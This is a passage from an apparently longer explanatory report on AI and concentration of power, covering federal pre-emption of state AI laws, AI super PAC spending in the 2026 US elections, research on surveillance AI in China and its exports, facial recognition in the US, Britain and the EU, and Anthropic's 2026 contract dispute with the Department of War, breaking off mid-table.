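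Such a bill may be hard to enact. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that legislation will have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation, and hopes this will produce a modest law. It could also produce no law, because Democrats might refuse a bill that overrides stronger state rules and Trump might veto one that doesn't. The state laws would then remain in place.

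### The argument for one national standard

Supporters of pre-emption say that one set of rules is better than fifty. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Democratic sponsor Scott Peters says he prefers uniform standards to a "fifty-state patchwork". The fixed-cost model supports him. Suppose ten states each pass a law that costs a company $200,000 a year to follow. A firm with $20 million in revenue would spend 10% of it on compliance, compared with 1% if a single national law cost the same as one state law. A firm with $10 billion in revenue would spend no more than 0.02% in either case. A single standard could therefore help small firms catch up with large ones.

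The argument that differing state laws burden small firms is much stronger for some laws than for others. A start-up selling recruitment software might have to follow different rules on automated hiring in every state where it has customers, but it has no duties under SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. The FRONTIER Act would override state rules for frontier developers, which burden small firms least. It would leave states free to regulate businesses that use AI, so most of the rules that burden small firms more would remain.

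A better argument for a single standard applies to frontier models. A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so it can't easily build a separate version for each state. One state with strict rules could in effect decide what people in the other 49 may use, though they have no vote there. Two states could also impose incompatible duties. A national legislature is the obvious body to settle such conflicts.

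On the other hand, pre-emption reduces the number of places where anyone can challenge the industry. A company that dislikes regulation now has to win in many legislatures, and a defeat in one of them can still bind it. If Congress alone could make rules, the company would only need to block bills there, and Congress has been slow to pass any. A moratorium with nothing in its place would therefore be a fairly strong sign that companies were escaping control, while a national minimum that states can exceed would be almost no sign of it.

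### Two rival super PAC networks

Companies and their executives can also try to change who sits in Congress by funding super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give money to candidates. Two networks of super PACs with opposite aims dominated AI-related spending in the 2026 elections.

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, together equivalent to half its initial funds. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. An earlier article, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), describes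 one of its purposes as punishing lawmakers who push state AI rules.

Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started some months later to counter it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that the money not be spent on elections. The effect of that condition is hard to judge, because a gift that pays for a group's other work can free its remaining money for campaigning.

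Leading the Future's list of donors may be incomplete. The super PAC moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's investigation. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

The rivalry is evidence against the idea that the AI industry as a whole is buying deregulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads an AI safety advocacy group, told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation, but Public First is a clear counterexample. Power over AI policy may still be concentrated, because people made rich by a handful of AI companies paid for much of the campaigning on both sides.

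### The New York primary

The networks' most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

Those figures add up to about $23 million, but Sledge calculated from federal records that the two networks spent $21.3 million. The articles may use different dates or count different committees, and Stan's figure for Public First is rounded. If $21.3 million is correct and Leading the Future did spend $8.1 million, Public First spent about $13.2 million. On either count, Bores's supporters outspent his opponents by at least 60%.

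The side with more AI money therefore lost. Leading the Future could call the result a success, since it wanted Bores to lose and he did. But Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters did not choose an opponent of regulation. Bores said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". One primary is not enough to tell whether the attacks caused Bores's defeat, because Lasher might have won without them.

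Other politicians may have drawn a different lesson. A state legislator considering an AI bill now knows that the bill could attract $8 million in attack advertisements and even more money in support. Which matters more to the legislator probably depends on whether they expect Public First to help.

### The November results

Many reports of the election put the industry's spending at $250 million, a figure that combines AI and cryptocurrency. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, puts the cryptocurrency share at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million, or a little under a third, for AI. Stan, using data from White's tracking project, gives an AI total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

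Combined totals also hide a difference in how the two industries spent their money. According to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), nearly three-quarters of the combined money went to competitive races, but cryptocurrency groups spent $64 million on a single Senate race in Ohio. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Their two main networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats.

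White, in *Election results*, counts a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or give one party only a slight lead. The morning after the election, news organisations had called 12 such races, and the side backed by cryptocurrency or AI money had lost nine. AI groups had spent money in nine of the 12:

| Race | AI money, including primaries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham | Lost |
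| Michigan Senate | $1 million for Mike Rogers | Lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, $612,000 against | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts | Won |
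| Colorado 8th district | $977,000 for Manny Rutinel, $600,000 against his opponent | Won |

These sums total about $10 million, roughly three-quarters of which backed the losing side. Stan gives a higher figure for South Carolina, $4.8 million, which would slightly raise that share. Leading the Future lost both of its races in the table. Public First backed the losing side in Alabama and the winning side in Nebraska and Colorado. The group that spent money supporting Rutinel is funded by a cryptocurrency billionaire but works mainly for AI regulation.

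The AI and cryptocurrency groups went undefeated in safe seats, as White points out, but their candidates there would have won without them. The results in competitive races are nearly as hard to interpret, because every losing candidate in the table was a Republican in a year when Republicans lost many races. Voters were also angry about data centres, and Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline". The money may have been wasted, or it may have narrowed a defeat that would have happened anyway.

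### What the money bought

Congress has not overridden any state AI law despite a campaign for pre-emption that has lasted nearly two years, and the leading bill has moved towards protecting the stronger state laws. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Political spending can also buy access, which may not show up in a vote. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) points to the White House's AI advisory council, whose members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Marc Andreessen. It also says that the White House intervened to spare Zuckerberg and Alphabet's chief executive from testifying at a Senate hearing. Seeking access explains the spending on safe seats better than trying to change election results does, because a grateful member of Congress is useful however large their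 majority. But a president might consult the heads of the largest technology companies even if they had never lobbied. Their access may come from their companies' size, in which case it is a consequence of concentrated power and the lobbying adds little.

The other possibility is deterrence, since super PACs can influence legislators who are never attacked but fear they could be. White attributes much of the cryptocurrency groups' leverage in Congress to this fear and thinks their losses have now weakened it. The same probably applies to AI, although Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, which it could spend against someone else.

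Successful deterrence leaves little evidence, because nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to write. But members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, about half of them aimed at reducing harms, according to figures cited by POGO. Fear of super PACs has clearly not stopped them from proposing regulation. It could still have stopped them from pressing for a vote, but most bills in Congress fail even without opposition from super PACs. Congress's inaction also hurt Leading the Future, which needed a new federal law to override state AI laws.

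An observer could test for deterrence more directly in 2027. If state legislators introduced fewer AI bills after the attacks on Bores, and the drop was larger where Public First was unlikely to defend them, fear would be a plausible cause. In Congress, the most useful evidence would be members who had supported strong state laws voting to override them after Leading the Future spent money on their seats. Friendly members who received help would be much weaker evidence, since the network presumably chose them because they already agreed with it.

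## How surveillance AI can strengthen an authoritarian government

In an authoritarian state, people who want a different government usually have to organise outside official channels, through protests, strikes or banned groups. Surveillance AI could help the government find them before there are enough of them to threaten it.

### From data to arrest

The process has five steps:

1. The state collects data from street cameras, websites and identity checks.
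2. Software identifies the people in the data, for example by matching a face on camera to an identity-card photograph.
3. Officials link the records, so that one file shows where a person lives, where they travel and what they post online.
4. The system flags likely opponents, using rules that officials wrote or patterns that software found in earlier cases.
5. Officials watch, question, threaten or detain the people it flags.

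China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that the central government began funding in 2001, combined most of these steps early on. According to *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020), its databases held residents' photographs, addresses and household details, along with a blacklist of people the police considered a threat to stability. Terminals in hotels, internet cafés and stations scanned identity cards. If a blacklisted petitioner (someone who takes complaints to higher authorities) booked a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey.

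That alert didn't need AI, because an ordinary database can compare the name on a ticket with a list. AI matters more when people haven't shown identification, as in a crowd at a protest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) reports that a police department in China's Heilongjiang province signed a contract in 2018 for a facial-recognition system covering at least 30 million people. An officer would need almost a year without a break to look at one photograph of each person for one second.

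### Why it matters who does the watching

Replacing informers and patrols with software would remove many people who could refuse to cooperate, and some who might warn their friends or invent accusations against their enemies. Xu points out that a large bureaucracy of human agents can itself threaten a dictator. Stopping protests early may also reduce the need for soldiers to put them down, which lowers the risk of a military takeover. There is some evidence that AI replaces some police officers. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers a year after buying facial-recognition AI, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The figures cover only new recruits, so they don't show whether, or by how much, the whole force shrank.

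Surveillance AI may not reduce the need for human enforcers, however. Xu found that local spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose after the first phase of Golden Shield, even though the central government paid for most of the system. A system that finds more suspects creates more work for police and prosecutors. China has also kept its human watchers. In *Xi Jinping’s Surveillance State*, Deng, Demes and Chen describe how digital technology is merging with grassroots organisations.

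The people who remain may also become harder to replace. A ruler who depends on a thousand technicians instead of a hundred thousand informers has fewer people to satisfy, but a disloyal technician could do much more damage than a disloyal informer.

### The effect on protest in China

*AI-tocracy*, by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, is the most detailed test of whether surveillance AI helps an authoritarian government keep control. The researchers used a database of news reports to find 9,267 episodes of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020. They searched almost three million government purchasing contracts and found about 28,000 that public security agencies, such as the police, had signed with facial-recognition companies. They then compared prefectures (administrative areas between a province and a county) quarter by quarter.

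They first asked whether unrest leads the police to buy more AI. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), AI purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher in the quarters before the unrest.

Something else, such as rapid economic growth, could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The researchers addressed this by using the weather, because a storm can keep protesters at home but probably doesn't otherwise affect police purchases of facial recognition months later. They took 18 weather measurements, including rain, thunder and visibility, and statistically selected the combinations that best predicted local unrest, given whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. When they counted only the unrest that these combinations predicted, the effect on purchases was larger,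 at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. This is good evidence that unrest causes the purchases.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduce later unrest. The most restless places buy the most AI, so a simple comparison could make AI look as if it caused protests. The researchers instead asked whether weather that favours unrest had less effect where the police already owned more AI. Leaving out the control variables, their model is:

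unrest = a × W + b × S + c × (W × S)

W measures how favourable the weather is to unrest, and S is the stock of AI that the police have already bought, both in standard deviations from the average. If c is negative, AI weakens the effect of the weather. The main estimates were a = 0.92 and c = −0.23. A one-standard-deviation increase in W therefore raises unrest by 0.92 in a prefecture with an average stock of AI, and by 0.69, a quarter less, in one whose stock is one standard deviation above average. A similar increase in the combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras cut the effect of the weather by more than half.

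When other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, bought AI, it had no clear effect. So the result is unlikely to come from a general difference between places that buy new technology and places that don't.

The reduction of a quarter is imprecise, as its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about zero to about a half. The stock of AI also isn't random, although the weather may be close to it. A prefecture that bought a lot of AI may also have recruited informers or tightened censorship. The researchers found that police hiring, officials' career incentives and past unrest didn't explain the result, but they couldn't test every alternative.

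Only about a quarter of the events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, such as a threat to boycott something. The results were similar for each type, though. The study is moderately strong evidence that facial recognition reduced open unrest in Chinese prefectures, but it doesn't show that people became happier with their government.

### The feedback loop between police and suppliers

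Beraja and colleagues also examined the companies that sold the technology, looking at each company's first contract with a public security agency in a prefecture where recent unrest had been above the median. Two years after that contract, the companies had released about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of these were for commercial customers. One likely reason is that police contracts give companies access to large amounts of surveillance video, which they can use to train software for other purposes. The companies also became more likely to start exporting.

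The researchers infer a feedback loop, which they call an "AI-tocracy". Unrest leads the police to buy AI, the AI suppresses unrest and entrenches the regime, and the sales help companies develop more AI. Economists have often expected autocracies to be bad at innovation, partly because inventors fear that the state will take what they build.

The study measures the two halves of this loop separately and doesn't test whether the software that companies developed after winning police contracts suppressed unrest better than their earlier software. It also measures innovation only roughly, by counting products. The researchers say that China's political stability doesn't depend mainly on AI, nor its AI industry mainly on repression.

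The loop also does not necessarily concentrate the industry. About 14% of the 7,837 facial-recognition companies won a public security contract, and the researchers found no sign that the others lost business or innovated less as a result. The government could therefore gain power over citizens while the market that supplies it remains competitive.

### Arrests instead of welfare

Xu examined what governments do with the information they collect. An authoritarian government can prevent unrest by arresting determined opponents, or by spending on welfare and public services so that fewer people want to join them. Arrests are often cheaper, but people hide their opinions from a government that might punish them, so officials don't know whom to arrest. If surveillance reveals who the opponents are, the government can be expected to spend less on welfare and public services.

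About 40 Chinese prefectures had completed the first phase of Golden Shield by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Public security spending then rose by 11.6% more in the early group's counties than in other counties. This comparison would be misleading if the early group already faced more pressure to repress, so Xu also used a model that accounted for the previous year's spending, which gave an increase of 3.6%. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds.

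By another estimate, counties in the early group spent about 29 million yuan more on security and 31 million yuan less on welfare than they otherwise would have. Welfare spending grew more slowly than elsewhere, but didn't necessarily fall. People who had never opposed the government may have lost out because it had less need to win their support.

The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties, in three waves completed between 2008 and 2012. Afterwards, the average pilot county detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other counties did. The average for all counties was 0.13, so political detentions nearly doubled. The gap had closed by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that dissidents had learned to hide. Other counties may also have installed similar cameras, since the pilots were supposed to demonstrate the system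 to them.

Golden Shield's first phase consisted mainly of databases, identity checks and keyword searches, so the spending results are evidence about digital surveillance in general, not modern AI. The spending data also end in 2007, only two years after the early group finished. Xu identified that group from awards for excellent work on the project, so those prefectures may have had unusually capable or enthusiastic police. Human rights organisations compiled the prisoner records, which must miss many cases.

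### Exports and global counts

Chinese companies also sell this technology abroad. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), Beraja, Kao and colleagues found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, in which companies from 36 countries sold surveillance AI to buyers in 136 countries. Chinese companies made 250 of the sales and American companies made 215. The table gives the average number of deals per importing country among the world's 100 largest economies.

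| Deals per country | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies made more than twice as many deals, probably in part because they are richer. But after allowing for wealth, distance and China's exports of other advanced technologies, the researchers found that China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports showed no such bias.

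Autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import surveillance AI from China in years when unrest was one standard deviation higher. Their imports hadn't been rising before the unrest, and mature democracies showed no similar response.

The Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology* index compiles data on 176 countries. In 2019, its sources showed AI surveillance in 75 of them. *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022), by the index's creator, gives the newest comparable count of 97 countries, 52 of them democracies. Some of the increase may reflect better information about existing systems.

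A count like this treats a country with one small trial the same as China. *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, published by IPVM, which covers the video surveillance industry, criticised the original index for failing to reflect how much more China used the technology than Western democracies did. More than half of the countries in the 2022 count were democracies, so the fact that a government has AI surveillance is very weak evidence that it is authoritarian.

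### Cause or selection

Governments that buy surveillance AI may already be repressive, or may have decided to become so. Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies that imported Chinese surveillance AI during unrest tended to have less free and fair elections by the end of the period studied. But imports from the United States were associated with a similar, though less certain, decline, and purchases of Chinese weapons also rose during unrest. The researchers conclude that the imports and the decline may both result from a government's attempt to tighten control.

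They also report that only one of the 21 countries that imported more surveillance AI from China during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. These are too few cases to rely on. If imports had no connection with democratisation, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

The right policy depends on whether surveillance AI causes repression or repressive governments are simply more likely to buy it. If they are only more likely to buy it, restricting exports will do little to protect anyone. The distinction matters less for a warning sign, which doesn't have to cause the concentration of power. For example, a government's purchase of facial recognition just after large protests is evidence of its intentions, even if the system never works.

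How a government uses a system is often better evidence than the system's stated purpose. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China. One is Sfera, a facial-recognition system in the Moscow metro that the authorities introduced as a convenient way to pay fares. By 2022, police had used Sfera to identify and detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Some past protesters said police arrested them before major holidays, when no protest was planned.

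Although Sfera looked like a payment system at launch, its connections to passport and public-service databases were a better warning sign, as was a 2022 Russian law that exempted intelligence and law enforcement agencies from its restrictions on biometric data. Such exemptions are public, so observers can find them before anyone is arrested.

Sania and colleagues studied systems with enough public documentation and looked for features that enable authoritarian practices. They left features that might prevent those practices for later research. Their cases show how surveillance AI can be used for repression, but not how often it is. They found some of the same features in democracies, including weak oversight and the merging of records from many sources.

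### Errors and hidden opinions

Surveillance AI can be dangerous even when it is inaccurate. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police use in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, collects biometric, medical, location and communications data on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Sania and colleagues found that the platform used advanced methods to collect data but simple rules, not machine learning, to select people for detention. Some of its signs of criminality, such as changes in facial expression, were arbitrary. Better data therefore let police detain people on a large scale without giving them sounder reasons to do so.

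Even a fairly accurate system can flag more wrong people than right ones, because determined opponents are rare. Suppose a system covers 30 million people, of whom 3,000 are organising against the government. If it flags 90% of the organisers and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else, it will list 2,700 correct names and about 30,000 wrong ones. Checking them all would take much of the labour the system was supposed to save. A government could detain everyone on the list instead, but punishing people more or less at random gives them less reason to obey. Xu cites research showing that targeted repression deters protest better than indiscriminate repression.

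Surveillance may also deter people less over time. Experiments by Xu, summarised in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), found that both digital surveillance and surveillance by people discouraged political participation. But Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that the effect on everyday compliance fades as citizens get used to the monitoring and reassess the risk of disobeying.

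A government with a lot of data can still misunderstand its citizens, because people may behave differently when they think it might be watching. Xu accepts that arrests could make people hide their opinions more carefully, which would worsen the problem that surveillance was meant to solve. The government could keep the arrests secret so that people continue to speak freely, but secret arrests deter fewer people.

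Suppressing protest can also deprive the central government of useful information, since it may learn from local unrest which of its officials are doing badly. If protests stop after a city installs facial recognition, the residents may be satisfied or frightened, and neither the government nor an outside observer can easily tell which.

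## Surveillance AI in democracies

Police forces in democracies buy much of the same technology as the police in China, often for purposes that most voters support, such as finding missing children or violent criminals. Such a purchase is therefore weak evidence that power is concentrating. The limits on how officials may use the technology are more informative, and four tests cover the main ones:

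1. Legal authority: has a legislature approved this use and set limits on it, or do officials rely on general powers that predate the technology?
2. Independent oversight: can someone whom the agency doesn't control inspect the system and stop it?
3. Breadth: how many people does it cover whom nobody suspects of anything?
4. Ease of reversal: could a court or a new government switch it off and delete the data?

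Ordinary policing often fails one of these tests. Police have always relied on broadly worded powers, and even a telephone directory includes many innocent people. Failing several tests is stronger evidence, but not as strong as it would be if the tests were independent, because an agency with no specific law to follow usually lacks oversight too.

The tests also leave out whom officials target. A narrow system used against the opposition would be more alarming than a broad one used to catch car thieves.

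### US immigration enforcement

In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the United States, agreed to pay the data analysis company Palantir about $30 million for a system called ImmigrationOS. According to the contract documents, the software would help ICE choose whom to arrest, track in near real time who was leaving the country voluntarily, and manage each case through to deportation. ICE added the work to an existing contract without inviting other bids, saying that only Palantir could deliver a prototype by that September. This may well have been true, since Palantir had supplied ICE's case management software for about a decade. That long reliance also suggests that a later government would find the company hard to replace.

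What such software can do depends on the records it can search. An executive order of March 2025 required agency heads to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records across the government. Immigration officials then sought two very large sets of data:

| Records | What officials sought | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | Addresses for 1.28 million people, of which the tax agency supplied about 47,000 | A judge blocked the sharing in November 2025, but an appeals court sided with the tax agency in a separate case three months later |
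| Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes | Personal details of about 79 million people | A judge blocked the sharing for the states that sued, then allowed basic details such as addresses but not health records |

The legal authority for this sharing is mixed. Congress has given ICE wide powers to find and deport people, but it let other agencies collect tax and health records for different purposes. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts sharing between agencies but exempts any "routine use" that an agency has announced in advance. The sharing fails more clearly on breadth, because most people on Medicaid are citizens or lawful residents. It is also difficult to reverse. A judge can forbid further sharing, but it is much harder to confirm that officials have removed 47,000 addresses from every file they copied them into.

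Some of this breadth is old. *American Dragnet* (2022), by Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology, found that ICE had already run facial recognition on the driving licence photographs of about one in three American adults. ICE's databases were already large more than a decade ago, so their size alone is not a sign of recent change.

Since May 2025, ICE officers have used a facial recognition app called Mobile Fortify on the street. It compares a photograph of someone's face with government records and returns a name and immigration status. Internal documents obtained by 404 Media, a technology news site, show that people can't refuse a scan and that the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, even those of citizens. Illinois and Chicago alleged in a January 2026 lawsuit that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times.

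ICE doesn't publish the kind of error figures that British police do. In an Oregon court case, an officer testified that the app had returned two different names for the same detained woman. One case can't establish an error rate, but even 1% would mean 1,000 wrong identifications in 100,000 scans. Mistakes would be hard to correct if officers trusted the app too much. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE had told the committee that officers could treat a match as definitive and disregard a birth certificate.

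Oversight inside the executive branch has weakened. In January 2025 the president removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, leaving it without enough members to act. In March the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, cut almost all the staff of its civil rights office. The department's own inventory of AI systems, published in January 2026, indicated that ICE had started using Mobile Fortify before finishing the impact assessment that federal policy requires.

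The purchase of ImmigrationOS is weak evidence that power is concentrating in the executive, because a government elected on a promise of mass deportations would probably have bought it whether or not it wanted to escape control. The government had less need to disable the offices that check for abuse, so their removal is stronger evidence. The courts' rulings on tax and health records are evidence that the executive hasn't escaped control entirely, since officials had to argue for the data before judges and didn't get all of it.

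Officers may also have used surveillance against critics. In January 2026 an immigration agent in Maine told a woman who was filming that he was recording her details for a "nice little database" and that she was now considered a domestic terrorist. The department denied having such a database. The agent may have been bluffing, but even an empty threat can discourage people from filming.

### Live facial recognition in Britain

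British police use live facial recognition to look for people in crowds. A camera, usually on a van, scans everyone who walks past, and software compares each face with a watchlist. If it finds a likely match, an officer decides whether to stop the person. London's Metropolitan Police immediately deletes the biometric data of people who don't match.

According to its annual report, the force scanned more than three million faces in 203 deployments in the year to September 2025. The system produced 2,077 alerts, of which the police counted 10 as false, and officers made 962 arrests. That is one false alert for about every 315,000 faces and one arrest for about every 3,300. Some of the arrests were clearly valuable. In January 2025, for example, the cameras identified a registered sex offender who was with a six-year-old girl, in breach of a court order. The figures don't show how many of the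 arrests the police would have made without the cameras.

They also leave out people on the watchlist whom the system missed. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software in 2023 and found that, at the recommended setting, it missed 11% of people on the watchlist.

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black. If half of those scanned were black, chance alone would produce eight or more about 5% of the time, but if 30% were, only about 0.2% of the time. The police don't record the ethnicity of everyone who walks past, so the published figures can't show whether the software is biased. The watchlist might also explain the result, since a list with more black faces on it gives a black passer-by more chances of a false match.

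The technology used to be much less accurate. When Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed the force's trials for a 2019 report, they could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct. Inaccuracy was a good argument against using the technology then and is a weaker one now, but a more accurate system gives the police more power over the people they look for.

Britain does worst on legal authority. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had used live facial recognition unlawfully, mainly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The court did not find the scanning itself disproportionate. Police forces responded by rewriting their own policies, and were still relying on general police powers, data protection law and human rights law when the Home Office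 opened a consultation on a dedicated law in December 2025.

Oversight is better, because the courts, the data protection regulator and the equality regulator are all independent of the police. However, a senior police officer approves each deployment, so these bodies usually become involved only afterwards. Deployments are easy to reverse while the cameras are on vans, but would be harder to reverse if police forces fixed the cameras permanently to buildings and street furniture. The Metropolitan Police began trying this in Croydon, in south London, in 2025.

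British live facial recognition therefore looks more like ordinary policing under weak rules than a sign that AI is concentrating power. Much longer watchlists, or a decision to keep the records of people who don't match anyone on them, would be good reasons to reconsider.

### The EU's ban and its exceptions

The European Union's AI Act has banned police from using real-time biometric identification in public places since February 2025. The ban has exceptions, but they are narrower than British practice.

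| | England and Wales, end of 2025 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | General powers | Exceptions apply only if a country writes them into its own law |
| Whom police may look for | People on a watchlist drawn up under police policy | Missing people and victims of certain crimes; people who pose an imminent threat to life or a terrorist threat; suspects in 16 types of serious crime |
| Who approves it | A senior police officer | A judge or an independent authority |

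In an emergency, European police can start before getting approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop and delete the data. The exceptions would not cover many of the people caught using the London cameras, such as someone who missed a court date for theft.

The ban covers only real-time identification. Police can still record a crowd and search the footage later, which the Act treats as a high-risk use with weaker safeguards. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for such uses until December 2027. The Act also exempts systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes.

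Hungary showed how much these limits matter. In March 2025 its parliament banned events such as Budapest Pride and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify and fine people who attended. Legal experts argued that this broke the AI Act, but that depended partly on how quickly the police compared the images. The measure also passes a narrow version of the first test because a legislature specifically approved it, though a legislature controlled by the ruling party is a poor safeguard against that party. More than 100,000 people are thought to have marched in June anyway, and the police later said they would not fine them.

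### Whether surveillance changes behaviour

The size of that march is a reason to be careful about assuming a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful activities because they think somebody might be watching. If the effect is real, surveillance can weaken opposition even when no official misuses it.

The best-known evidence comes from Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016), which compared monthly views of English Wikipedia articles before and after June 2013. That month, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, which revealed how extensively the US National Security Agency monitored the internet. The articles matched 48 terrorism-related keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, and the data ran from January 2012 to August 2014.

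Views of these articles had been rising until June 2013, when they fell suddenly by between 20% and 30%, depending on the measure, and then continued to decline. Other groups of articles that Penney used for comparison didn't show the same pattern, so a general fall in Wikipedia traffic is a less likely explanation.

There are other possible explanations, though. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably raised interest in terrorism just before the revelations, so some decline would have followed anyway. The view counts available at the time also left out Wikipedia's mobile site, which was growing quickly. This would matter if readers of terrorism articles switched to their phones sooner than other readers. Penney also couldn't see who the readers were, so he couldn't tell whether a person had been frightened or had lost interest.

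In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar pattern in Google search volumes for 282 terms in 11 countries. They asked people to rate how likely each term was to get them into trouble. After June 2013, searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Together, the studies make it fairly likely that the revelations had some effect on what people read and searched for.

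The evidence that surveillance deters people from organising a strike or a protest is weaker than the evidence that it deters them from reading about al-Qaeda. In a 2019 survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, 38% of people aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police used live facial recognition. People don't always do what they tell a survey, as the Budapest march suggests, although some may have joined that march because the government had tried to stop it.

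### Anthropic's contract limits

American law sets few specific limits on how the government may use AI to analyse data about its citizens. One supplier, Anthropic, tried to set some by contract, which led to its 2026 dispute with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.

The U.S. military had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and help with offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic couldn't enforce these terms through the software or see what the military asked Claude to do. In late 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic to replace the terms with permission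 for "all lawful uses".

Anthropic objected that too much surveillance is lawful. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. He thought this was legal only because the law hadn't caught up with the technology. He objected more narrowly to autonomous weapons, accepting that they might prove essential to national defence. He thought current models were too unreliable to control them, and offered to work with the department on improving them.

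The department's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. If so, keeping the two limits would have made little practical difference to it, but it rejected the idea that a supplier could set such limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, defended this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He argued that a military can't plan with confidence if the supplier of an essential system reserves control over lawful uses of it.

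On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk if it refused, or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei called these threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to national security.

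Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, though agencies such as the Department of War had up to six months to switch. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The Treasury and several other agencies stopped using Anthropic within days. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws, so two courts had to decide whether he could.

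### Two courts, two answers

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military purchasing | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
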